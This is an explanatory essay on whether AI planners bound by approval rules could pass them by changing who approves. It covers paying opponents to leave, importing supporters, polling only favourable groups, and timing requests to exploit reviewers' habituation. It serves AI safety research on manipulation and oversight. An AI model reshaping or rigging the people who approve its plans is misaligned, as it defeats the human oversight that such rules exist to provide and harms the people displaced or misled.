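# Can AI planners satisfy approval constraints by changing who approves?

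## What is an approval constraint, and in what ways can it be met?

An approval constraint is a rule that allows a plan to go ahead only if at least a stated number or share of people approve it. Referendums on new constitutions and shareholder votes on mergers work this way. Researchers now propose similar rules for AI systems, hoping that even a very capable system will then do only what enough people accept. A system can meet the constraint by finding a plan that more people like, by changing people's minds, or by changing which people the rule counts. Researchers have studied the third way much less than the other two.

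A *planner* is a system that searches for the plan that best serves its objective, within the limits people set. Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* sketches one setting for such systems, in which people give guidance and delegate planning and implementation to AI. Joseph Carlsmith's definition of agentic planning, reproduced in the forum essay *investigating the role of agency in ai x risk*, adds that the system works from a model of the world. A model good enough for planning a road or a power grid will probably include some information about the people who have to approve the plan.

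The people, or other beings, whose approval counts make up the *approving population*, and anyone who belongs to it has *standing*. The *threshold* is the share of the population that must approve, from a bare majority up to unanimity. If the population has *n* members and *s* of them approve, the plan passes when

$$\frac{s}{n} \ge \alpha$$

where α is the threshold.

Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) study this rule formally in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* In their model, each voter assigns a value to every option and approves those that reach a personal cut-off. Society then accepts every option that at least α*n* of the *n* voters approve. The right α depends on the case, and they mention 90% for some settings and 40% for others. They also prove that threshold rules are the only ones that meet four conditions together: the rule judges each option independently of the others,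 treats equally placed options alike, ignores voters' identities, and never drops an option because one more voter approves it. All of this assumes a fixed list of voters, but a planner that acts in the world may be able to change that list.

Proposals for AI differ a good deal over whose approval should count. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (2022) starts with a software agent posting a photograph of its user with friends, and argues that the friends must agree first. Ideally, everyone whom an action harms or might harm would have to consent, which sets the threshold at unanimity. In *The Axiom of Consent*, Farzulla (2026) weights people by how much they have at stake, and requires those who consent to hold a certain share of the total stake. Only unanimity satisfies the axiom itself, and any lower threshold relaxes it. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*,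 Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) count everyone a system affects, often the public at large, and would first ask them whether anyone should build the system for that use at all.

Some approval constraints don't specify whose approval is needed. A statement from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, calls for a ban on superintelligence until, among other conditions, there is "strong public buy-in". It doesn't specify which public or how much support is enough. Anyone who wanted to declare the condition met would have to choose both, and could choose them to get that result. Similarly, Farzulla notes that a mistake about who has a stake can lead to a mistake about what his own rule authorises.

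### Approval as a limit and approval as a target

An approval constraint differs from the goal of being popular, though the two are easy to confuse. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, built a system with the goal of being popular. Groups of four people put money into a common fund, which grew by 60% and was then returned to the players under a redistribution rule. The researchers used neural networks that imitated human players to train an AI to design the rule that would win the most votes, then had real players vote on the result. The AI's rule won 66.2% of the vote against an equal split, 60.8% against a rule that paid players in proportion to what they put in, and 54.5% against a rule that rewarded the fraction of their own money that players contributed. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews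 this work alongside research on auctions and taxes.

That system's goal was to maximize approval, so every extra vote was an improvement. Under an approval constraint, the planner has a different goal, and approval only determines which plans it may choose from. If the threshold were 60%, the results of 66.2% and 60.8% would both pass, and the difference between them would not matter to the planner. The 54.5% result would fail.

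A planner comfortably above the threshold has no reason to pressure voters, but one that is a few approvals short may have a very strong reason, because everything the plan would achieve depends on those few approvals. A vote-maximising system could also gain from changing its voters, but Koster and colleagues assigned the players to groups themselves, and the AI could not change the assignment.

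Real designs can mix the two. In *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026), people back or oppose an AI agent by contributing a special currency, and the agent receives computing power only if support exceeds opposition by a set margin. That requirement is a limit. Once the agent is past the margin, further support releases more computing power, up to a safety ceiling that no contribution can raise. An agent that wants computing power therefore has a reason to keep seeking support after it has met the margin.

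### A town of 100 residents

For example, a town of 100 residents might require 60% of them to approve a plan. If a planner whose objective is to shorten journeys proposes a new road and only 45 residents approve, the plan is 15 approvals short. The planner can close this gap in several ways, each of which changes a different part of the fraction (approvals divided by residents).

| Route | Example | Approvers | Members |
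|---|---|---|---|
| Change the plan | Move the road away from the school | Up, if residents like the new plan better | No change |
| Persuade | Convince an opponent | +1 | No change |
| Remove | Induce an opponent to leave town | No change | −1 |
| Add | Bring in a supporter | +1 | +1 |
| Replace | Sell an opponent's house to a supporter | +1 | No change |
| Choose whom to ask | Poll only the streets that want the road | Depends on who answers | Depends on who answers |

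Removing, adding and replacing members are all forms of *reshaping*, which means changing who is in the approving population rather than what its members think. Each method requires a different number of people. For example, 25 departures would be enough, because 45 of 75 is exactly 60%. Residents also come and go for their own reasons, so a fair test of reshaping compares the population with the *baseline population*, the one the town would have had if the planner had done nothing.

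Persuading and replacing have identical entries in the last two columns. Dong and colleagues require, for the sake of fairness, that a rule ignore voters' identities. Such a rule cannot distinguish an opponent who changed their mind from one who left and was replaced by a supporter. Ignoring identities is desirable when the list of voters is fixed, but if the list can change, the vote count alone will never show that reshaping took place.

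Designers of approval constraints intend them to be met by changing the plan. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) describes AI that helps people with conflicting preferences find a policy that appeals to all of them. One of its suggestions is that each person confide in the system privately, so that nobody regrets having been candid. This would help a planner write a better plan. But the planner would also learn which residents would withhold approval and why, which it would need to know to reshape who approves.

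Changing the plan and changing the population are less distinct than the table suggests. Suppose that only residents affected by a road may vote on it. Moving the road from the east side to the west side then changes both the plan and the electorate. Under Farzulla's definition, too, the set of people with a stake is specific to each decision. This is usually harmless, because a resident whom the road no longer affects loses little by losing the vote. But a planner could abuse it by spreading the noise so thinly that most of the people who hear it fall just below the threshold for having a stake.

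### Shares and absolute numbers

In a town of 100, requiring approval from 60% of residents is the same as requiring it from 60 residents, until the population changes. Suppose 45 residents approve of a plan. If 25 opponents leave, the plan passes under the share rule, because 45 is 60% of the remaining 75, but it is still 15 approvals short under the number rule. If 15 supporters move in instead, the plan meets the number rule with 60 approvals, but that is only about 52% of 115 residents. Removing opponents therefore can't satisfy an absolute number, though adding supporters satisfies it with fewer newcomers than the share rule would need.

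Chandra and colleagues use both kinds of test. Their agent needs a margin over the opposition and, as a guard against capture, a minimum absolute amount of support, so driving away every opponent would not be enough. However, their measure of support heavily rewards adding supporters. It takes the square root of each contribution, adds the roots and squares the sum, so the number of contributors counts for more than the amount each gives. In their worked example, five supporters who give 4 units each score 100, while a lone objector who gives 36 units scores 36. A sixth supporter giving 4 units would raise the supporters' score to 144. The mechanism assumes that another system has already screened out fake supporters by verifying that each contributor is a distinct human being, a check that real newcomers would pass.

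A share also depends on what goes in the denominator. The Scottish Affairs Committee's *The Referendum on Separation for Scotland* records that Scotland's 1979 devolution referendum required 40% of the whole electorate to vote Yes, and that devolution did not proceed because the vote fell short. Under such a rule, an elector who stays at home has the same effect as one who votes No. If the denominator were ballots cast, staying at home would remove the elector from the fraction, so keeping opponents away from the polls would have the same effect on the share as removing them from the town.

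### Standing, measurement and aggregation

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute gives the fullest account of these possibilities in his work on social choice, meaning any procedure that turns many individual views into one collective decision. Baum (2020) argued that society has no single aggregate view for an AI to discover, because the result depends on three prior decisions: whose views count (standing), how to find out what those people think (measurement), and how to combine their views (aggregation). In the town, standing is the residency rule, measurement is the ballot, and aggregation is one vote each with a 60% threshold. These decisions are different in a market, where people with more money have more say.

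Society's view cannot settle these questions, because somebody has to settle them before a collective view exists. Bachmann and colleagues would like such questions to be answered democratically too, and suggest a deliberative council with expert advisers. That may well be better than leaving them to engineers, but someone would still have to decide who sits on the council.

Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, asks how people could tamper with standing, measurement and aggregation. He separates tampering with the system's design from tampering during what he calls implementation, when the system is in use and its rules stay the same. Designers can give standing only to their allies, ask loaded questions, or draw districts to favour one side. GCRI's summary under the same title reproduces a ballot from Nazi Germany's 1938 referendum on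 annexing Austria, on which the circle for Yes is larger than the one for No. During implementation, people can pursue the same aims by acting on the population. They can change standing by driving rivals out of the count (his starkest example is killing them), or change measurement by forcing rivals to assimilate. Baum lists no way to tamper with aggregation during implementation, because he treats any change in how the system combines views as a change of design, even when a hacker makes it later.

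Reshaping belongs under standing, and both stages matter for it. A developer could write the town's residency rule so that seasonal workers, who dislike the road, have no vote. An auditor would find this by reading the rule. But if the rule is fair and 25 opponents have moved away because someone gave them an incentive to leave, the auditor will find nothing wrong with the rule and will have to look at what happened in the town.

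The map omits changing the plan, because a better plan leaves the voters as they were. It puts keeping eligible people from voting under both standing and measurement. Baum lists intimidation and lies about the date of an election under standing, but later objects to preventing people from voting because it leaves their values out of the measurement. The Scottish rule suggests that the right category depends on the denominator. If approval is calculated as a share of the whole electorate, a resident who misses the vote keeps her standing and counts against the plan, but if it is calculated as a share of ballots cast, she in effect loses her standing for that vote.

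### Who does the reshaping

Baum is mostly concerned with people and states manipulating the AI. His authorised designers include engineers, the organisations that employ them, and outside parties with a recognised role in governance. Unauthorised outsiders can hack the system or trick its designers, and after deployment any group with enough force or money can act on the population directly. In the town, the firm that built the planner might press for a convenient residency rule, or a landowner who stands to profit might move supporters in.

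It is more troubling that the planner itself could change who votes, even without ill will. Suppose it can offer housing grants. It could then plan to offer opponents generous grants to move to the next town, and hold the vote once they have gone. If that plan shortens journeys more than any other plan that passes the 60% rule, a search for the best permitted plan will return it. This can happen even if the developer didn't intend it, and the residents who left may be pleased with the grant.

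Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) raise a similar but more general worry in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*. They argue that AI agents which plan over long periods have an incentive to deceive people and thwart human control, and that tests are unlikely to reveal this tendency in sufficiently capable agents. Their argument does not single out electorates. Chandra and colleagues come closer to that case. Their agent has no currency and no vote, but they still name its power to manipulate the people who govern it as the central open problem of their design. The older theory of funding public goods has no counterpart to this problem, because a public good such as a bridge cannot lobby for its own funding.

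Even so, their formal test covers only part of the danger. Under this test, a mechanism is robust if the decision stays the same when the agent shifts people's valuations by up to some limit. The set of people is fixed, so the test applies to persuasion but would not detect an agent that brought in supporters or drove opponents away without changing any remaining person's valuation.

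## When does changing the approving population pay?

A planner that can influence who lives in the town can still propose every plan it could have put to a fixed list of voters, because it can always leave the list alone. It can also propose some new ones, such as paying opponents to move away and then building the road. So the best plan it can get through is never worse than before, judged by its own objective, and may well be better. If *F* is the set of plans that pass with the baseline population, *R* is the larger set that pass once the planner can also change the population, and *V* is the value of a plan after costs, then

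$$\max_{x \in R} V(x) \ge \max_{x \in F} V(x)$$

The residents' welfare doesn't appear in this inequality, and they may end up worse off.

The argument requires that the planner can leave the population alone, because population changes it can't prevent may hurt it. If 62 of the 100 residents support a road, but the prospect of construction drives away 10 of those supporters before the vote, only 52 of the remaining 90 residents support it. That is about 58%, so a plan that would have passed fails the 60% rule.

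*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the Alignment Forum, describes a more general pattern. When designers forbid an action that serves a system's goal well, the system tends to find a very similar action that the ban doesn't quite cover. According to the article, this is likely in settings too complicated for anyone to list all the similar actions. A town with a housing market is such a setting, unlike noughts and crosses, where a designer can check every square. If an approval constraint blocks the unpopular road, the planner may find a very similar plan that builds the same road but slightly changes who lives in the town.

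### How many people each route takes

With *n* members, *s* approvals and a threshold *t* (α in the earlier formula), the shortfall is *d* = *tn* − *s*, which is 15 in the town.

If *k* opponents change their minds, the plan passes when (*s* + *k*)/*n* reaches *t*. If *k* opponents leave, it passes when *s*/(*n* − *k*) reaches *t*, and if *k* supporters arrive, when (*s* + *k*)/(*n* + *k*) does. Solving each for *k* gives

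$$k_{\text{persuade}} = d, \qquad k_{\text{remove}} = \frac{d}{t}, \qquad k_{\text{add}} = \frac{d}{1-t}$$

rounded up to whole people. For the town, that means 15 conversions, 25 departures or 38 arrivals. Replacement takes 15 swaps, each of which needs one departure and one arrival.

The formulas differ because these changes close the gap by different amounts. An opponent who changes her mind closes it by one approval. An opponent who leaves closes it by only *t*, because her departure lowers the number of approvals required but doesn't add one. A supporter who arrives adds one approval but also raises the requirement by *t*, so he closes the gap by 1 − *t*. Replacing an opponent with a supporter combines the last two effects and closes the gap by one approval, the same as changing an opponent's mind.

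| Rule in a town of 100 with 45 approvers | Persuade or replace | Remove | Add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 60% | 15 | 25 | 38 |
| 90% | 45 | 50 | 450 |
| Unanimity | 55 | 55 | Impossible |
| 60 approvals, whatever the population | 15 | Impossible | 15 |

Political scientists already use the arithmetic of the 50% row. *Varieties of Clientelism* (Gans-Morse, Mazzuca and Nichter, 2014) studies political machines, parties that hand out benefits in direct exchange for support. When a machine pays an opponent to switch sides, it gains a vote and its rival loses one, a net gain of two. Paying the same opponent to stay at home only takes a vote from the rival, a net gain of one, so at 50% removal takes twice as many people as persuasion.

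Removing opponents takes 1/*t* times as many people as persuading them, so the gap narrows as the threshold *t* rises. At 90% removal takes about 1.1 times as many, and under unanimity it takes the same number. People usually demand a high threshold to protect minorities. It does make importing supporters hopeless, but it also makes an opponent's departure almost as useful to the planner as her consent. If one holdout is blocking a plan under unanimity, the planner needs only that person to leave.

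These counts assume that everyone who leaves is an opponent and everyone who arrives is a supporter. A planner with less information can still make progress. If a person who leaves would have approved with probability *q*, each departure closes the gap by *t* − *q* on average. The share of approvers rises only if *q* is below the current share, so the planner needs a large enough group that approves less often than the town's 45%. For example, 38 departures from a district where one resident in five approves would be enough. Random departures would not work, because the share of approvers would stay at about 45% however many people left. If opinion follows neighbourhood or class, the planner may not need to solve the separate computational problem of picking out the best individuals.

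### What the planner would pay

Suppose plan A is worth 100 to the planner and has 45 approvers, while plan B is worth 60 and has 70. Under the 60% rule B passes and A fails. A planner that takes the population and its opinions as given will settle for B, so getting A through is worth an extra 40. Dividing 40 by the number of people each route requires gives the highest price per person at which that route beats settling for B:

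| Route to plan A | People | Worth it if each costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade or replace | 15 | 2.67 |
| Remove | 25 | 1.60 |
| Add | 38 | 1.05 |

Each departure lowers a plan's value through anything the planner's objective penalizes, such as spending or delay. If each departure lowers plan A's value by 1.50, then 25 departures lower it by 37.50, leaving A worth 62.50, slightly more than B.

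To choose between the routes, a planner would compare the resources each needs to close the gap by one approval. Persuading an opponent takes the resources for one conversion. Removing opponents takes the resources for one departure divided by *t*, and adding supporters takes the resources for one arrival divided by 1 − *t*. At a 60% threshold, removing an opponent is more efficient than persuading one if it takes less than 60% of the resources.

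Some people cost less to influence than others, so the best plan will often combine methods. Gans-Morse and colleagues give an example in which a political machine has $100 and twelve possible recipients. It does best by buying six of them, for eight net votes. It pays two opponents to switch sides ($10 and $40), two supporters to vote when they otherwise would not have ($10 and $20), one opponent to stay at home ($10), and one non-voter with no preference to vote for the machine ($10).

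A secret ballot can make it more worthwhile to change who votes. *Negative Vote Buying and the Secret Ballot* (Morgan and Vardy, 2012) models a buyer who can pay people either to vote a certain way or to abstain. Paying for abstention is never the best use of money under an open ballot, but under a secret ballot the best mix is to pay lukewarm supporters to turn up and lukewarm opponents to stay at home. This is probably because the buyer can see who stayed at home but not how anyone voted. A planner facing a secret ballot would have the same trouble checking whether persuasion had worked, but could easily see that an opponent had moved out.

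Raising the threshold can make the planner accept a higher cost per departure, because the stricter rule blocks the plan it would otherwise have accepted. At 90%, plan B fails as well, but the planner can get it approved with 23 departures. If no other plan would pass and doing nothing is worth 0, this is worthwhile when each departure costs less than about 2.61, compared with a limit of 1.60 under the 60% rule. If departures cost less than about 1.48 each, the planner would do better to arrange 50 of them and build A.

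Now add a plan C, worth 55, which 90 residents approve. The planner can build C without moving anyone, so reshaping the population is worthwhile only if departures cost less than 0.90 each. The incentive to reshape thus depends heavily on the value of the best plan that current residents would approve. Designers who want a high threshold without a strong incentive to reshape should care a good deal about whether the planner can find plans like C.

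### When the incentive disappears

The planner has no incentive to change who approves if the plan it ranks highest already passes, or if it cannot affect who has standing to approve. It also has no incentive if moving people loses more value than the better plan adds, which is more likely when the planner's objective counts the harm to those who leave.

Reshaping can also backfire. Under the 60% rule, each opponent who leaves lowers the number of approvals needed by 0.6. But if resentment over each departure turns more than 0.6 remaining supporters against the plan on average, the planner ends up further from the threshold than it started.

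Glaeser and Shleifer (2005), in *The Curley Effect*, built a formal model of when this kind of strategy helps a politician. They named the effect after James Michael Curley, a mayor of Boston who favoured his poor Irish supporters and used spending and insults to encourage richer Protestants to leave. In the model, a leader taxes the rival group and gives the proceeds to his own, losing some of the money on the way. Members of both groups can then move in or out. If voters' personal leanings are spread evenly, a small tax raises the leader's share of the vote when

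$$\frac{m\,\ell}{\rho\,(1+\rho)} > \frac{w\,c}{2(1-p)}$$

Here ρ is the size of the rival group relative to the leader's own, *m* is how fast that ratio falls as the tax rises, and ℓ is how strongly people prefer a leader from their own group. On the right, *w* is the fraction of the money lost, *c* is how much voters react to past policy, and *p* is the chance that the next challenger comes from the leader's own group. The tax benefits the leader when people leave readily and vote along group lines, and when waste loses him little support.

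In this model, a leader finds a bad policy more attractive when people can leave easily, because those who leave are the leader's opponents, whereas economists often expect mobility to discipline a government. A long time horizon also makes a bad policy more attractive. Glaeser and Shleifer use these two conditions to explain why some mayors with similar motives did not follow Curley. New York covered 303 square miles to Boston's 48, so it was much harder to get people to move beyond the city limits and commute. Harold Washington, Chicago's first black mayor, was 60 when he was elected and had little time to benefit from a changed electorate. Glaeser and Shleifer call these explanations conjectural, and also suggest that New York's machine politicians may have cared more about money than votes, which would have given them a reason to keep the rich in town.

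Developers can shorten an AI system's horizon on purpose. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) describe a training method that rewards each action only for its immediate results and for an overseer's forecast of how useful it will be later. They prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control later states or later rewards. If such an agent offered housing grants this year to win a vote next year, winning the vote would not add to the reward for the grants. But the agent would still have an incentive to influence whoever judges its current action, and an overseer who thought the grants were a good idea would reward them anyway.

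Changing who approves is also more likely to pay in a small population, because the number of people to move grows with the population while the value of winning may not. *Voter Buying* (Hidalgo and Nichter, 2015) studies Brazilian towns where politicians pay outsiders to transfer their voter registration. In 2012 the median gap between the top two candidates for mayor was 652 votes in municipalities of under 100,000 people and 29,296 in larger ones. In one case prosecutors found payments of up to about $24 per voter. At that price, 652 votes would cost less than $16,000, and 29,296 would cost about $700,000.

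No direct measure of voter importing exists, so Hidalgo and Nichter studied what happened when Brazilian election courts removed ineligible voters from the rolls. Because the courts order an audit when a municipality's electorate exceeds 80% of its population, they could compare towns just above and just below that line. Audits cut the electorate by 12 percentage points and the chance that a mayor won re-election by 18 points, from 53% to 35%. According to MIT News' *A cleaner ballot box*, importing voters costs more than stuffing ballot boxes, and Hidalgo sees its use as a sign that cheaper ways of rigging a vote were unavailable. This fits the pattern that *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes, because people who could not use one method switched to a similar, more expensive one.

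### Displacement as a means and as a side effect

Many projects displace people who object to them. For example, a reservoir may flood the valley where its opponents live, so that they have moved to another district by the time of the vote. This counts as deliberately reshaping the approving population if the displacement helped to get the plan chosen. One way to check is to ask whether the planner would still have picked the reservoir if the residents had kept their votes.

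Tom Everitt and colleagues formalize this question in *Agent Incentives* (2021) using *causal influence diagrams*. These are graphs with arrows from causes to effects, where some nodes stand for the agent's decisions and others for its objectives. An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable if it can change how well it does through that variable. A diagram allows for such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the agent's decision through the variable to an objective.

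In the town, the path starts with the planner's offer of housing grants. The grants affect who lives there, and therefore the share of residents who approve. That share determines whether the planner may build the road, which would shorten journeys. Membership is on this path, so the diagram allows for an incentive to control it. We can test whether the planner has that incentive by keeping the road and the grants but using the population that would have existed without the grants. With 45 approvers out of 100, the road would not be approved, so the planner was relying on the change in membership. Plan B would pass with either population, so a planner that built B would have no such incentive.

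The planner must also be able to affect the variable. *Incentives from a causal perspective* gives the example of Mr Jones, who wants healthy grass. He would like to control the weather but can't, so he has no instrumental control incentive over it. Likewise, a planner that can't change the electoral roll has no such incentive over the roll. The diagram shows only whether an incentive exists. Showing how strong it is takes a cost comparison like the one between plans A and B.

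Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, illustrate the difference between a means and a side effect with a small simulated world. An agent earns points for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent barges the person into the river and takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues then score the agent's actions as though the person were still on the path whatever the agent did, so barging gains nothing and the agent takes the long way. But if the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way.

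By this standard, the search returned the reservoir partly because it displaced the valley's residents, if the planner foresaw that they would leave before the vote and the plan would have failed with them still voting. This holds even though the site also had good engineering reasons behind it. Under an approval constraint, such a displacement is part of how the plan succeeds. The displacement is a side effect if the plan would have passed anyway, or if the planner's model did not connect the flooding with the vote. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) likewise makes intention depend on what the agent believes about causes and effects.

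Judging this from the outside is much harder. Coleman Young was mayor of Detroit for most of the period between 1970 and 1990, when the black share of the city's population rose from 43.7% to 75.7%. He first won by four points in an election that split along racial lines, and his later margins were all wider. Glaeser and Shleifer argue that his taxes and cuts to services pushed white residents out. But they admit they can't be sure he meant to do this, because suburbanisation, the decline of the car industry and racist hostility to Young also drove people away.

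Removing the incentive doesn't stop side effects either. Farquhar and colleagues also tested their method on a simulated system that recommends articles, where users grow more interested in whatever they see. The method slowed the drift in users' tastes, but even random recommendations caused some drift. They conclude that removing an incentive makes a system safe only if its side effects are harmless. Large building projects would often fail that condition, since they displace people whether or not anyone benefits from those people being gone. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) uses the broader term *impact incentive* for an agent's tendency to influence something, either as a means or as a side effect.

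### Does an incentive mean that the planner will act on it?

An AI system may not act on an incentive even when it has one. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) explain in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that the system may have too little data, training or capacity, or its training may have settled on a strategy that is decent but not the best. For example, a planner might never learn that housing grants can affect a vote. Carroll and colleagues add that the incentive itself depends on how easily the system can influence people.

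This objection weakens as planners improve. A planner that searches better is more likely to find a plan that includes reshaping, if that is the best plan permitted. Most of the reasons Carroll and colleagues list are shortcomings that developers are trying to fix.

A better reason for doubt is that developers may train a system to refuse such plans. Its objective and the approval rule would then not fully describe what it will do. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained systems hold back in practice. Conversely, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues warn that a model with a "character" of its own may game its rewards in ways its training never encouraged, even after developers have removed the incentive.

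Carroll and colleagues nevertheless expect a significant part of the manipulation that AI systems learn to come from incentives in training, and developers can look for those incentives before deployment. The main difficulty is drawing the right diagram. For example, it is hard to separate a person's beliefs from her preferences. An electoral roll is easier to diagram because it states exactly who is a member, while a rule that gives a vote to everyone a plan affects is harder because each new version of the plan changes the membership.

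## Can a planner get approval by choosing whom it asks, or when?

Moving people takes time and money, and a planner may not need to do it if the rule leaves open whose approval counts. Suppose 50 of the town's 100 residents live north of the river, where 35 approve of the road, and 50 live south of it, where only 10 do. A poll of the whole town gives 45% and fails the 60% rule, but a poll of the north alone gives 70%. If the rule requires only 60% in "a neighbourhood poll", the planner can get its road by polling the north, without changing anyone's mind.

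Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study a general form of this problem, in which an agent learns its goal from people while already acting on that goal. People's answers determine the agent's *reward function*, the rule that scores how well it has done, so the agent gains if it can steer people towards a goal that is easy to achieve. An approval vote is simpler because it only permits or forbids a plan, but a planner can gain from steering it in the same way.

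### The child who chooses which parent to ask

In their main example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. Banking is the easier career to do well in, so the child's reward is 10 if the answer is banker and 1 if it is doctor. The child asks one parent, whose answer settles the matter. Whether she can steer the answer depends on what she believes about her parents beforehand:

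| What the child believes | Expected reward from asking the mother | Expected reward from asking the father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is a separate coin toss | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

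A process is *uninfluenceable* if its result depends only on facts outside the agent's control. When the parents agree, the right career is already such a fact, and asking either parent just reveals it. Formally, each possible world μ has its own probabilities for the reward functions *R*, and these account for everything the agent concludes from a history *h* of actions and observations:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

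The agent's actions can affect what it knows about which world it is in, but not which reward function belongs to that world.

A process is *unriggable* if no strategy changes the reward function that the agent ends up with on average. If π is a strategy and *e*(*h*) is the average reward function after history *h*, then

$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi)\, e(h)$$

must be the same for every π, from every point in the history onwards. Parents who toss separate coins meet this condition, because the chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks. But the process is still influenceable. In the world where the mother's coin says banker and the father's says doctor, the child becomes a banker if she asks her mother and a doctor if she asks her father, so no single reward function belongs to that world.

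When the child knows how her parents disagree, the process is *riggable*. Armstrong and colleagues say it is then hardly learning, because the child chooses her own career by choosing which parent to ask.

A planner that knew nothing about opinion on either side of the river couldn't rig the poll, like the child whose parents toss coins. If it can survey local opinion before it picks a neighbourhood, it can rig the poll, just as the child could if she overheard her parents talking first. A better model of the voters can therefore make a rule riggable without any change to the rule.

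Asking residents at random helps only if the planner must accept the first sample. A random sample of 10 residents has about a one in four chance of including at least 6 of the town's 45 approvers. If the planner can request a new sample after each failure, its chance of passing within five attempts rises to about three in four.

A riggable process can also lead an agent to accept losses that serve no goal. Suppose asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1, whichever career the child ends up in. The child still asks the mother, because 10 − 1 is more than the 1 available from asking the father. Yet asking the father would have been better for a future banker and for a future doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice, and that every riggable process would lead to one under some relabelling of its reward functions.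 In the town, the planner might pay for an expensive poll in the north that improves neither the road nor any alternative to it.

### Fair odds are not enough

An agent can still exploit an unriggable process, as Armstrong and colleagues show with a game of chess. A coin toss decides which side the agent plays, and normally the agent gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it gets one if its side loses instead. The chance that it will be rewarded for a white win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent does best to swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

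An auditor who looks only at a planner's average approval rate could miss a similar trick. Suppose a planner has two projects and sends one to a review panel that approves everything and the other to a panel that approves nothing. The average is the same whichever way it assigns them, but the planner chooses which project gets approved.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, they can construct an uninfluenceable one with the same average reward function after every history, if they can use a large enough set of possible worlds. For the coin-tossing parents, they assign an equal blend of the two careers' rewards to each world in which the parents disagree. The world in which both say banker gets one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. Whichever parent the child asks, these rewards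 average to the reward for the career that parent names.

This theorem offers limited protection, because two processes with the same averages also have the same best strategy. The chess agent would still lose on purpose under the reconstructed process, even though that process is formally uninfluenceable. The result has to depend on the right facts, not just on facts the agent can't change. For an approval constraint, somebody therefore has to settle whose opinions count before the planner starts work.

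### What the agents did in a simulation

Armstrong and colleagues also tested the parent example on a small grid. The agent starts next to a pile of money, worth 10 to a banker, and a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. The father is one square away and the mother two, and each move subtracts 0.1 from the agent's reward. Until the agent asks a parent, it treats the two careers as equally likely to be right.

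They compared an ordinary agent with a *counterfactual* one, whose goal is whatever the mother would have said if the agent had gone straight to her. They then scored both agents by the mother's answer:

| The parents' answers | What the ordinary agent does | Reward it expects | Reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
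| Both doctor | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Separate coin tosses | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Agreed, either equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother is sure to say banker, the ordinary agent wastes four moves visiting her, because only an answer it has heard can change its goal. A planner might similarly stage a consultation whose result it already knows. When both parents are sure to say doctor, the ordinary agent avoids them because it values a 50% chance of being a banker more than the certainty of being a doctor.

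An approval constraint prevents a planner from avoiding a vote as long as a plan that nobody has voted on counts as rejected. If plans instead go ahead unless enough people object within 30 days, the planner again has a reason not to ask.

The counterfactual method works for any learning process. Armstrong and colleagues explain it with the example of a message in an envelope. An agent that must follow a message somebody wrote an hour ago can't influence its goal, but if the message will be written in an hour, the agent can write it itself. It can't do this if it must follow the message that people would have written had they never switched it on. In the town, the equivalent is to count the approvals that the baseline population would have given. This safeguard is only as good as the estimate of those approvals.

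Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running. They also point out that "asking" and "parent" need exact definitions in advance. If a town can admit new residents or redraw its boundaries, "resident" would need the same kind of definition.

### Asking the same person later

Even when the rule names the people to ask, the planner may be able to choose when to ask them. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied how people review code changes proposed by AI agents. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points over time, 65% became more likely to approve and the rest became less likely. The reviewers' comments suggested that they were getting used to the agents' work and checking it less, rather than simply learning how far to trust it. A planner could exploit this by submitting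 many harmless plans before a controversial one.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person whose changing judgments the AI can influence. It adds the person's *cognitive state* to the standard model of step-by-step decisions. This state includes anything that affects how the person judges the AI's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Each cognitive state has its own reward function.

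In their main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. Showing them turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and he goes back to normal if the AI stops. Ordinary Bob gives −100 to each step at which the AI shows him conspiracy theories and 10 to each step at which it does nothing. As a conspiracy theorist, he gives 100 and −100. Over three steps, the totals depend on which Bob does the judging:

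| Who judges the three steps | AI always shows conspiracy theories | AI does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | 100 | 30 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 300 | 30 |
| Bob as he was at the start | −300 | 30 |

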